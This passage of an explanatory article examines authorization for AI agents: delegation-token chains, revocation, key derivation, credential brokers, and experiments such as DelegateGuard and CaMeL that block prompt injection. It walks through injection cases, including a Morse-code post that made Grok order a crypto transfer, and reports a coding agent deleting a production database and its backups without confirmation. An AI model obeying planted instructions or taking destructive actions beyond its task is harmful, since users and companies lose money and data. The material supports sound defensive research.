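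The tokens don't control what happens after the bank accepts a request. The bank still has to turn "electricity company" into an account number, a step Niyikiza leaves to the tool. If a thief can edit Ana's saved payees through some other function, he can replace the number and every check on the chain will still pass. The chain also reveals information the bank doesn't need, in this case that the orchestrator may read Ana's mail.

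### What happens to the parent token

Deriving a narrower token does not cancel the broader one. In June 2026, on the IETF's mailing list for OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another, Neil Madden asked Niyikiza why he had not simply used macaroons. Madden pointed out that someone who receives a narrowed macaroon never gets the earlier code and so cannot go back to the broader version. With AATs, the receiver gets the whole chain, including the parent tokens, so something else has to stop the bill payer from presenting the root token by itself.

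Niyikiza replied that the root token is useless without the orchestrator's private key. He had deliberately kept parent tokens valid because an orchestrator often derives several narrow tokens and still needs its own authority. He conceded that AATs lack the protection Madden described. He chose public-key signatures because the service checking a chain often belongs to a different organisation from the issuer.

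Both answers are reasonable, but the AAT's protection depends on each agent having its own key. Suppose the company runs the orchestrator and the bill payer on the same server and gives them the same private key. The bill payer can then leave out its payment token, present the root token alone and pay up to $500. The bank cannot detect that the two programs share a key. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but this is not one of the six invariants.

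### Asking the server at every step

Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693, 2020), the orchestrator would send its token to an authorization server and request a narrower one for the bill payer. The server decides what to grant and issues a new token. If the bill payer then delegated part of its task, someone would have to contact the server again.

The resulting token can record earlier actors in a nested field called "act". According to Asor, the standard has services consider only the current actor when they decide whether to allow a request, and treat the earlier ones as history. The bank therefore has no chain of limits to check for itself and relies on the server to have narrowed the authority correctly at each step.

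Contacting the server lets it see each delegation, apply new rules immediately and refuse an agent that is no longer trusted. But every step takes time, and delegation stops when the server is unavailable. Niyikiza wanted to avoid both problems, since agents may call tools in rapid succession or work with an unreliable connection.

The Agent Identity Protocol, described in a March 2026 paper, also uses chains that services can check without contacting the server. It uses a single signed token for one step of delegation and a Biscuit for several.

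| Format | Who can make a narrower token | What a service needs to check a token | Can the service mint tokens with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder | The root secret key | Yes |
| Biscuit | Any holder | The root public key | No |
| AAT | Any holder, up to the maximum depth | The root public key | No |
| Token exchange | The authorization server | Typically the server's public key, or an answer from the server | No |

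In all four, whoever controls the root key or the authorization server can issue a token for anything.

### Which threats the tokens stop

Niyikiza lists the threats that AATs reduce and those they do not. The first list includes an agent that follows planted instructions, invents an argument outside its limits, or tries to give a sub-agent more authority than it has. It also includes a sub-agent that an attacker has taken over completely, since the attacker gets only what the sub-agent's token permits. In Ana's case, a thief who controls the bill payer between 2:00 and 2:10 can send payments of up to $200 to the electricity company. He might overpay her bill, but he cannot send money to himself or read her mail.

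Confused deputies are on the same list, although an agent using an AAT acts under a token for the task at hand, unlike Hardy's compiler, which had a standing license. If the token covers several resources, someone can still steer the agent to the wrong one. The root token in the example permits payments to three recipients, so a false message might cause the orchestrator to pay the landlord instead of the water company.

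The threats that remain are:

- *A malicious or compromised root issuer.* It can issue a root token with no limit on amount or recipient, and AATs can neither detect nor constrain this.
- *A compromised enforcement point.* If the bank's software skips the checks, the limits have no effect.
- *Harmful use within the limits.* Tokens do not restrict how often an agent uses them or in what order.
- *A stolen holder key.* The thief can use the agent's full authority until the token expires.
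- *Attacks on the model itself*, such as extracting its instructions and using them to predict or manipulate what it will do.

The first list includes a compromised sub-agent and the second a stolen agent key, although the token limits both in the same way. Niyikiza seems to have sorted the sub-agent by whether the attacker can go beyond the token, and the key by whether the attacker can use the token at all. Neither list rules out losses to Ana when an attacker takes over an agent.

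An orchestrator in the middle of the chain can do harm while obeying every invariant. If the root token permitted payments to any recipient, a compromised orchestrator could derive a token that permits payments only to the thief. The bank would accept this token because it is narrower than its parent. Each extra step in a chain adds another agent that has to choose sensible limits, which is one of Niyikiza's reasons for having a maximum depth. Asor suggests a low maximum, such as 5, and notes that it does not restrict how many children one parent can have. The orchestrator could still derive a hundred payment tokens from a single root token.

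Moving the root key from the orchestrator to a separate issuer limits a compromised orchestrator to what its root tokens permit until they expire, instead of all of R, the set of everything Ana's login permits. This holds only if the issuer refuses requests for broader tokens. An issuer that signs whatever the orchestrator requests, much like the signing service in the Binance theft, would in practice give it all of R again. The draft says the issuer should verify whether the requester may have each tool, but leaves the method to whoever runs the issuer.

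### Expiry, revocation and a new root key

The company can respond to a stolen key by letting tokens expire, revoking them, or replacing the root key. How much each response helps depends on which key the thief has.

#### Expiry

If a thief copies the bill payer's private key at 2:02 and the payment token expires at 2:10, he has eight minutes to make payments. At one every five seconds, a program could make 96 payments, worth up to $19,200. The token allows payments only to the electricity company, so the thief would gain nothing and Ana could probably get the money back. If the token had allowed any recipient, he could have kept it all. A short lifetime is therefore a poor substitute for narrow limits or for a running total at the bank.

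Niyikiza recommends a maximum lifetime of 90 days for any token but urges much shorter ones in practice. The last token in a chain should last about as long as one tool call, and a root token no longer than the task. Asor similarly recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of the chain.

Short token lifetimes offer almost no protection against a thief with the root key, who can issue a new token whenever the last one expires. They also offer little protection when an orchestrator is deceived, since it may need only a few seconds to send a false payment.

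#### Revocation

The draft does not define a way to revoke a token before it expires. Niyikiza accepts this omission so that services can check chains without contacting anyone, which also leaves them unable to learn that a token has been revoked.

Asor's format lets each token refer to a published status list, which services can download and keep for a while. A short-lived token can therefore expire before a service learns that it was revoked. If the bank downloads the list every 15 minutes starting at 2:00, and the company revokes the payment token at 2:02, the bank will find out at 2:15, five minutes after the token would have expired. The list is more useful for tokens that last for days. Under Asor's proposal, a service may also treat everything derived from a revoked token as revoked, so cancelling the orchestrator's token would also stop the bill payer.

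For revocation to take effect immediately, the service has to check with another party at the time of the request. Birgisson and colleagues describe a macaroon restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service that the token is still valid. With this restriction, requests fail when the revocation service is down.

The company can revoke the tokens it knows about, but a thief who has copied the root key can sign new ones on his own computer, and the company will have no record of them until someone uses one.

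#### Replacing the root key

If the root key is stolen, the company should replace it. The company makes a new key, the bank and the other services install the new public key and stop trusting the old one, and the company issues new root tokens. All the tokens that the thief signed with the old key then fail, including any nobody knew about, but so do all the old legitimate tokens.

Niyikiza recommends that services be able to trust several root keys at once, so that a company can change keys without interrupting its customers. This suits a planned change, but after a theft, the thief can use the old key for as long as the services accept it. The company then has to choose between rejecting the old key immediately, which causes a short outage for every customer, and giving the thief more time to use it.

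Replacing the key does not undo the harm already done. The bank may not be able to recover Ana's money, and the thief has already read her mail. Replacement also fails if the thief still has access to the machine where the company keeps the key, because he can copy the new key too. Keeping the key on a machine with no network connection would make both the original theft and a repeat harder.

If the company is dishonest, replacing the key doesn't help, because the company makes and holds the new one. Only a service that stops trusting any of the company's keys can end the company's power to issue tokens. Whoever edits the bank's list of trusted keys therefore has authority over the root issuer, like the person in Saltzer and Schroeder's example who can change the list of people allowed to edit another list. If Ana could edit the entry for her own account, she could cut the company off without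 its cooperation.

### Keys derived from one seed

Chains of tokens narrow what each holder may do. Many cryptocurrency wallets arrange keys in a similar tree, but for a different purpose. They compute many keys from one secret, called a seed, so that the owner only has to back up the seed. The usual method is BIP32, a Bitcoin standard from 2012. Each key it produces gives its holder full control over that key's account.

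BIP32 gives each key a companion number, the chain code. A public key together with its chain code is an extended public key. To make child number i by the ordinary, or non-hardened, method, the wallet computes an offset h and adds it to the parent's private key:

h = first half of HMAC-SHA512(chain code, parent public key and i)
child private key = parent private key + h (mod n)

Here n is a fixed, very large number. Because h depends only on the extended public key and i, anyone with the extended public key can also compute the child's public key without any private key. An online shop can use this to give each customer a new payment address while keeping the private keys elsewhere.

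The same convenience creates a weakness. A thief who has the parent's extended public key can compute h. If he also steals one child's private key, he can subtract:

parent private key = child private key − h (mod n)

As a small example, let n be 97, the parent's private key 42, and the offset for child 3 equal to 61. The child's private key is 42 + 61 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97. The thief has the 6 and can compute the 61, so he recovers the parent's key as 6 − 61 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97. He can then compute the private key of every other child by adding that child's offset. If the offset for child 4 is 30, its private key is 42 + 30 = 72.

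The shop's server holds no private keys, and the child's key seems to control only one account, so neither half of this attack looks dangerous alone. If the parent is itself a non-hardened child and the thief has the extended public key one level up, he can repeat the subtraction to get that level's private key too.

Hardened derivation, which is also part of BIP32, prevents this by using the parent's private key to compute the offset:

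h = first half of HMAC-SHA512(chain code, parent private key and i)

With hardened derivation, a thief who has the child's private key and the parent's extended public key cannot find h, so he cannot subtract it to recover the parent's private key. But the shop can't compute new addresses from the extended public key either. Hardening only prevents someone from deriving a parent key from its child, and anyone with the seed can still compute every key in the tree.

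AESP, a 2026 protocol for AI agents that make payments, derives each agent's key from the user's master key. In such a design, the type of derivation determines how much a stolen agent key exposes. If the derivation is hardened, or uses another one-way function of the master secret, a thief who steals one agent's key gets access only to that agent's account. If it is non-hardened, a thief who also has the parent's extended public key could compute the parent private key, and from it the keys of the user's other agents.

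A dishonest controller also leaves different evidence in the two kinds of tree. A company that holds the seed can recompute the bill payer's key and sign with it, and the bank can't distinguish that signature from the bill payer's own. A dishonest root issuer that has never held the bill payer's private key must issue a token to some other key, so the bank's copy of the chain will show that a different holder made the payment. This helps Ana only if the bill payer made its own key outside the company's control, and the bank keeps the chain and lets her see it.

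## Where the root sits when an AI agent acts for a user

No token in a delegation chain can permit more than the first one, so whoever writes the first token sets the limit for the rest. When Ana types a request to her assistant, one program turns it into a grant, another finds credentials for the work, and each service decides whether to accept the result. Several of these parties may be able to do far more than the request needs.

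### One request, from Ana to the bank

Suppose Ana types, "Pay this month's electricity bill and put the next due date in my calendar." In a system with all the usual parts, the request passes through five steps:

1. Ana signs in through an identity provider, a service that confirms to other services who she is.
2. An interpreter, usually a language model, turns her sentence into a grant. This one might permit reading her mail, paying the electricity company once and adding one calendar entry. A token issuer signs it.
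3. The orchestrator plans the work and gives each sub-agent its part.
4. The bill payer asks for a payment. A credential broker, which keeps the real credentials and attaches them to requests from agents that hold none, adds the credential for Ana's bank account.
5. The bank's enforcement point checks the request, and the bank pays.

Some systems have no broker, and one model may act as both interpreter and orchestrator. The table shows who could do everything Ana can do.

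| Party | Could it act with Ana's full authority? |
|---|---|
| Ana | Yes, and so could someone who picks up her unlocked phone. |
| Identity provider | Yes, at every service that accepts its word about who is signing in. |
| Interpreter and token issuer | Yes. The issuer can sign a grant for anything, and the interpreter can obtain one if the issuer signs whatever it writes. |
| Orchestrator | Only if it holds her login or can obtain any grant it asks for. |
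| Credential broker | Yes, if it stores her full login. Otherwise it can do whatever its stored credentials permit together. |
| Enforcement point | Only at its own service. The bank can move her money but cannot read her mail. |

If one company runs the interpreter, the issuer, the orchestrator and the broker, these rows describe a single controller, because an administrator who can change the software can use any of them.

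*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, arranges the parties in five layers: the user, the company that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. Authority should start with the user and shrink at each layer, but in practice it may not start with the user. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which the survey examined, an agent runs under a service role, a set of permissions in the company's cloud account. Amazon checks every call against the role, but the role does not identify the person the agent is working for. When one agent calls on another, it uses permissions attached to the role, not a narrower version of what the user delegated. If Ana's company built its assistant this way, anyone who could edit the role could widen what the agents can do.

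### Instructions hidden in an email

A language model receives Ana's request, the company's instructions and the text of her emails together, and cannot reliably tell which parts are orders and which are only material to read. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger exploits this by sending Ana an email that tells the agent to transfer her money to the stranger.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this as a confused deputy problem. The stranger has no authority over Ana's accounts, so he uses hers through an agent that is allowed to read his email but was never supposed to obey it. The possible harm depends on what the agent can do at that moment, so even a crude message to an agent with Ana's full login is more dangerous than a brilliant one to an agent that can only read.

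One agent can read the malicious message and another can do the harm. The survey cites a demonstration in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one connected agent to the next, like a computer worm. An agent with long-term memory can also store the text and treat it as trusted weeks later.

Filters and special training make models less likely to obey such text, but an attacker can keep trying. If the hidden instruction in each email independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The survey therefore treats these defences as a useful first layer and puts the firm limit outside the model.

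Its main example is a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to fetch the salary from the personnel system and then to send an email. The enforcement point refuses both actions, whether or not the text has been recognised as malicious, because the grant covers only reading that week's calendar.

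This constructed example is an easy case because the task only involved reading. Ana, however, asked for a payment, so her grant has to permit one, and paying a false electricity bill is the same kind of action she ordered. To catch the false bill, the enforcement point would need data showing that the account number came from an email and not from her saved payees.

Where the check happens affects what it can catch. A check beside the orchestrator can detect that the account number came from an email, but a program that contacts the bank directly will bypass it. Nobody can bypass a check at the bank, but the bank may receive only a valid token, an amount and a recipient. The survey therefore recommends checks at several points. It also suggests that an agent that has read untrusted text should need new authorization before it changes anything. Under that rule, Ana's assistant would have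 to ask again after opening her mail.

### Four ways to hold the credentials

The access an attacker can gain through a hidden instruction also depends on who holds the credentials. As before, R is everything Ana's login permits, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are what the mail, calendar and payment tokens permit. The table assumes that the agent reading the email obeys the instruction and can send text out, and that anyone who copies a token can use it.

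| Arrangement | What the hidden instruction can reach | What the attacker can copy for later |
|---|---|---|
| One agent holds Ana's full login | Everything in R, including payments of any size and the account settings | The login, which works until someone changes it |
| The orchestrator holds all three narrow tokens | A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃: her mail, her calendar and repeated payments of up to $200 | All three tokens, which work until they expire |
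| Each sub-agent holds only its own token | Her mail directly, and the rest if the orchestrator acts on what the mail sub-agent reports | The mail token |
| A broker holds the credentials and the agents hold none | Whatever the broker will do for an agent that obeys the instruction | No credentials |

Replacing Ana's full login with three tokens helps even when the orchestrator holds all of them, because an attacker can no longer change her password, lock her out or create new tokens. Each token's limits also restrict a thief who steals only that token. But an attacker who takes over the orchestrator through an instruction can use all three.

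The orchestrator also sees all the results together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers relationships that none of them reveals alone. The survey found that none of the mechanisms it reviewed limits such combined use to what the original task needs.

If each sub-agent holds only its own token, signed by a separate issuer, the orchestrator has no permission at any of the three services. It can still tell the mail sub-agent to read, the calendar sub-agent to write and the bill payer to pay. If they all obey, its authority is A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃, the same as when it held the tokens itself.

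The gain comes from keeping the orchestrator from reading the email. If the mail sub-agent can return only an amount and a due date, an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach the orchestrator as a sentence, though it may get through in a free-text summary.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a related weakness. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a request that starts out slightly wrong can pass through all three. The paper proposes building agents that question ambiguous requests or ask a person. A bill payer that did this might stop some false payments, but it would rely on the judgment of a model, which the same text might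 mislead.

### What a credential broker changes

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list credential brokers among the usual parts of the software around a model. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a version called a credential wallet. It runs as a separate program and accepts only requests in a fixed format. When the agent requests an action, the wallet checks its policy and, if the action is allowed, produces the signed proof the service needs. The private key never enters the text the model processes, so instructions in an email cannot make the model reveal it. All refusals should look identical, because an attacker could otherwise learn the policy by trying different requests.

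Let S be everything the stored credentials permit, and let P be what the broker's policy allows a particular agent. Then:

the agent's reach through the broker = S ∩ P
the broker's reach = S

If the policy gives the mail sub-agent read access only, an attacker who controls the sub-agent through a hidden instruction can only read through the broker. If the policy allows everything, S ∩ P = S, and an agent can do anything the credentials permit even though it holds none of them. The thieves who robbed Binance used a signing service in much the same way, without seeing a key.

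A broker therefore moves the root to another program. If it stores Ana's full login, S = R, and the broker can do everything Ana can. The root is still better placed there than in a language model that reads strangers' emails, because a broker can be a small program that follows fixed rules and doesn't need to interpret prose. A thief who takes over an agent also finds no credential to take away, so he can make requests only while he controls the agent.

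A break-in at the broker is worse than a break-in at one agent, and a company's broker may hold every customer's credentials. A dishonest company can use the stored credentials directly, or edit the policy and let an agent use them. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the service through which a user issues and revokes tokens can be attacked. If someone deceives the orchestrator, the broker's policy helps only as much as the limits on a token would.

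### Who decides what the sentence permits

All these limits depend on a grant or policy that somebody has to write. People give agents goals, such as "triage these tickets", rather than lists of permitted actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization envelope" for what an enforcement point would need: the permitted operations, the objects and recipients, the time allowed and how far the agent may delegate. Ordinary OAuth permissions are much coarser. For example, "files.read" allows reading files but does not specify which files a task needs or when the task is over. A newer OAuth extension can carry more detail, but a program or person still has to translate the user's goal into that detail.

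Suppose Ana types, "Pay this month's bills." A narrow reading permits one payment each to the electricity and water companies, at the account numbers she has saved. A broad reading permits paying any bill that reached her inbox this month, up to $500 each. Both fit her words, and the rules of a delegation chain cannot guarantee that the grant matches what she meant. If the interpreter chooses the broad reading, the grant covers a false invoice for $450, and the money can go to a stranger even though the tokens pass every check.

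If the interpreter writes the grant before anyone reads the mail, the grant can't name the companies Ana owes, so it has to be broad. If the interpreter reads the mail first, anyone who sends a false invoice can influence the grant. One solution is to take the recipients from a list Ana saved earlier and use the mail only for the amounts. Another is to let the agents prepare the payments and have Ana approve the exact list before anyone issues a payment token.

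Subramanian and Sengupta use the second approach in an example about booking a holiday. A traveller gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a token with a $5,000 budget. Atlas gives a flight agent a token to search for seats and hold them, within a $1,500 limit, and gives other agents similar tokens for hotels and restaurants. None of these agents can pay yet. Once the traveller has approved the whole plan, Atlas revokes their tokens and issues new ones for spending specific amounts. If the traveller revokes Atlas's own token, services that check the chain will refuse every token issued under it.

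Atlas still divides the budget. If it issued spending tokens for $1,500 to the flight agent and $4,000 to the hotel agent, each token would be within Atlas's own spending limit, but together they would exceed it by allowing $5,500. The airline and the hotel would each see a valid chain. Someone has to keep a running total, and an agent can't be relied on to do this if a hidden instruction has taken it over.

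Tomašev and colleagues propose a more structured grant of authority. The delegator should keep dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part, then specify the resources and reports for that part. A sub-agent should receive only the access its part needs, down to particular operations such as reading certain rows of a database.

They also propose rules about which permissions an agent may grant to others, since an agent that can use a permission competently may be a bad judge of whom to trust with it. Ana's orchestrator could be allowed to pay up to $500 itself but to authorize others to pay no more than $200, and only to payees on her list. Such a rule would help against a deceived orchestrator if the bank or a separate issuer enforced it.

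The paper calls a central orchestrator a single point of failure and suggests markets in which agents bid for tasks. That would spread the work among more agents, but whoever turns Ana's sentence into the first task description would still set every agent's limits.

Asking Ana to approve each payment gives her final control over the grant, provided she reads what she approves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. *Authorization Architectures* adds that a bare "Allow this action?" doesn't show what the person is agreeing to, and recommends showing the action, the recipient and the sources that influenced the request. But if the orchestrator draws that screen, an attacker who controls the orchestrator can falsify the screen, as happened with the web page Bybit's signers used.

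In a long chain, Ana cannot reasonably check every agent herself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority. Accepting liability may get Ana her money back, but it does not reduce what the agents below can do.

### A token for managing domain names

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent also deleted the backups, that it did not ask for confirmation, and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

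The agent used a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove domain names. In a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole programming interface, including the command to delete stored data. He added that Railway gave no warning when he created it.

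In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the interface ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any program with a valid token. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the interface for programs lacked this protection. Two months earlier, Tomašev and colleagues had given deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task that needs stricter controls.

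The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, reports significant data loss. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. The delay makes a deletion reversible, but it does not restrict anything else a broad token permits.

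Nobody attacked PocketOS or deceived the agent, so this was the kind of accident that least privilege is supposed to contain. Crane meant the token only for managing domain names, but its permissions didn't enforce that limit. If they had, the deletion would have been impossible, whatever the agent decided to do.

### A public reply that moved money

A theft on 4 May 2026 involved the account that Grok, an AI chatbot, uses on the social network X. The account was meant for posting public replies, but it also had a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet came from Bankr, a cryptocurrency service whose bot, Bankrbot, carries out transactions that people request in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it.

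CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft. The attacker tagged Grok in a post written in Morse code. Grok posted a translation, which was a plain instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds came back.

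The attacker may also have widened the wallet's powers beforehand. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that he gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which switched on full transfers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also says he sent the membership, while CryptoSlate reports only that he found one in the wallet. The exact sequence is uncertain because the attacker's post is gone and much of the detail comes from Bankr and the cryptocurrency press. Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection led Grok to issue the transfer instruction.

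Like Miller's Bob, Grok had permission only to send messages, but through Bankrbot it had authority over a wallet. Grok needed no key, so keeping keys away from the model did not protect the money. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the bot was designed to prevent this kind of attack by ignoring Grok's replies, but that the company lost this rule when it rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block. A limit on the amount or a list of approved recipients, enforced outside both models, could have stopped the transfer even without the original rule.

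### Official guidance and standards

Official bodies have so far focused more on tracing what agents do than on where the root should sit. The main American document that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* discusses is a 2026 concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards institute NIST. It is not a standard, and nobody has to follow it. The concept paper identifies gaps in authentication, governance and non-repudiation (the ability to prove later who authorized an action). It notes that companies did not design their audit systems for agents that delegate to other agents, and calls for logs that the agents cannot tamper with.

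Such logs would help after someone compromises or deceives an agent, but they would expose a dishonest company only if someone else kept a copy. Many companies may be far from having them. In a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. The alliance recommends short-lived tokens, controls on delegation between agents, and audit trails. Singapore's framework for agentic AI also calls for traceability.

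The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its relevant duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in employment or essential services. These systems must record events automatically and let people monitor and interrupt them. A household assistant like Ana's would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also leaves the design to the provider, so it does not specify who may hold a user's login.

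Technical standards are also incomplete. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Its July 2026 revision lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when a service refuses a call. This covers one connection between an agent and a tool server, and does not send the bank Ana's purpose or the chain of agents behind a request. Zhu and Cai similarly conclude that MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, make systems easier to connect but do not establish trustworthy delegation. AIMS, a proposal that covers more of the problem, was still one group's draft in August 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted it.

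## What experiments show about narrow authority for AI agents

If Ana's assistant reads strangers' email, something other than its language model has to decide which actions to allow. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built systems that do this and tried to defeat them with hidden instructions. The most useful experiments report how often the model attempts the attacker's action, how often the system carries it out, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still finishes. The last figure matters because an enforcement point that refuses everything would stop every attack but leave the agent useless.

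### Refusing an action the model has proposed

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested an enforcement point for agents that hand work to other agents. A trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into a first grant. The grant names its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation the grant allows. Agents can pass on narrower grants, under much the same attenuation rule as in a token chain. When an agent proposes an action, the enforcement point checks it against every item in the grant and checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it derives from.

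The test used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. The attacker planted an instruction to send data outside, create a wider grant or act under a cancelled one. The attacker hid this instruction in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. Combining the five workflows, three hiding places and three violations gave 45 attacked runs.

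Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 runs, respectively. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals, which was almost guaranteed because each one broke a rule that the enforcement point checks. The blocking confirms that the code follows its rules, but how often the models proposed the attacker's action is more informative.

A longer study with Qwen had 90 runs, half of them attacked. The agents exchanged messages, learned why the enforcement point had refused an action and could try once more. In one email run, the model asked for the same forbidden transmission again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 (84.4%) to nine (20%), and the agents finished all 45 ordinary tasks with it in place.

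The study attacked each of the five workflows nine times, once for every combination of three agent arrangements and three hiding places. All nine attacks on code review caused a leak, and none of the attacks on the other four workflows did. The rate of 0.20 therefore reflects one vulnerable workflow in five. If two of the five workflows had had this weakness, the rate would presumably have been 0.40.

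### A permitted destination that outsiders can read

The code-review agent is supposed to post comments in a repository, where outsiders can read them. A hidden instruction can therefore leak the secret by making the agent put it in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this. If an enforcement point ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, it cannot stop leaks to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders.

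The proof is short. Write the enforcement point's decision as

D(holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination, history of the grant)

D does not take the message itself as an input. If it allows a harmless comment, it will also allow one whose text has been replaced with a secret, as long as everything else is the same. Anyone who reads the destination then reads the secret.

The proposition applies to far more than DelegateGuard. If Ana's token lets an agent post to her building's online notice board, the agent can post her bank balance there, no matter how soon the token expires or how many servers signed it. The proposition would not cover a cap on post length, because a cap takes account of quantity, but even a strict cap would not stop the agent from posting something as short as a password.

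Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak in a set of scripted runs, but the agents completed only 20% of their ordinary tasks, because many of those tasks required sending the same confidential material to someone entitled to it. The researchers recommend using grants to control who may send what where, and a separate content check for destinations that outsiders can see.

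In the same scripted runs, a fixed list of allowed destinations leaked at the same rate as DelegateGuard, 0.20. DelegateGuard's more elaborate grants made a difference in ten other cases, which it blocked and the fixed list let through. In five of them, a worker tried to act after someone had cancelled its task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. For one short errand with one agent, Ana might do nearly as well with the list.

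### When the first grant is wrong

So far the adapter had written a correct first grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues then kept the enforcement point unchanged and altered the adapter's output, repeating the 45 attacks and 45 ordinary tasks each time. These are some of the results:

| First grant | Attacks that succeeded, out of 45 | Ordinary tasks blocked, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
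| One extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| Missing data labels | 0 | 0 |
| Missing data labels and one extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| One extra operation | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |

When one extra destination was added for convenience, two thirds of the attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard's code worked as designed throughout. It stopped the other 15 only because they relied on cancelled grants.

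The last column suggests that a grant with an extra destination would last longer than one that blocks all the ordinary work. Users will soon complain if they can't work, but an extra destination doesn't get in their way, so they have no reason to suspect it until data goes missing.

Of the results here, this one is the most relevant to the root. The adapter is in the root's position because every later grant comes from the grant it writes. The experiment covers an honest mistake, but an attacker who took over the adapter could add the same destination deliberately.

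### Keeping a stranger's text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects an earlier stage. It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. The second reads the outside material but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If Ana asks for her electricity bill to be paid, the program might find the latest bill, use the second model to extract the amount, and pay the saved account. An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a step, but it can still supply a false amount, so CaMeL relies on separate policies to restrict the values a tool may accept.

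CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that several agents are not safe together even when each one uses it. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One sub-agent reads the database, where an attacker has planted a request to email the data to an outside address. Both that sub-agent and the orchestrator keep to their plans. The orchestrator then puts the summary into its message to a second sub-agent, which sends notifications and treats the orchestrator as its user. The planted text is now part of a trusted request, so the second sub-agent plans an extra email.

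The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into two compartments, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction compartment. Ana's mail sub-agent could then report a bill in full without its text becoming an instruction to the bill payer.

They measured both versions on 949 attacked tasks per model, using AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, which they had adapted for several agents. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

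| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the successful attacks, and multi-CaMeL stopped the rest. With the two strongest models, multi-CaMeL had few attacks left to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero successful attacks on GPT-5.5 as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested.

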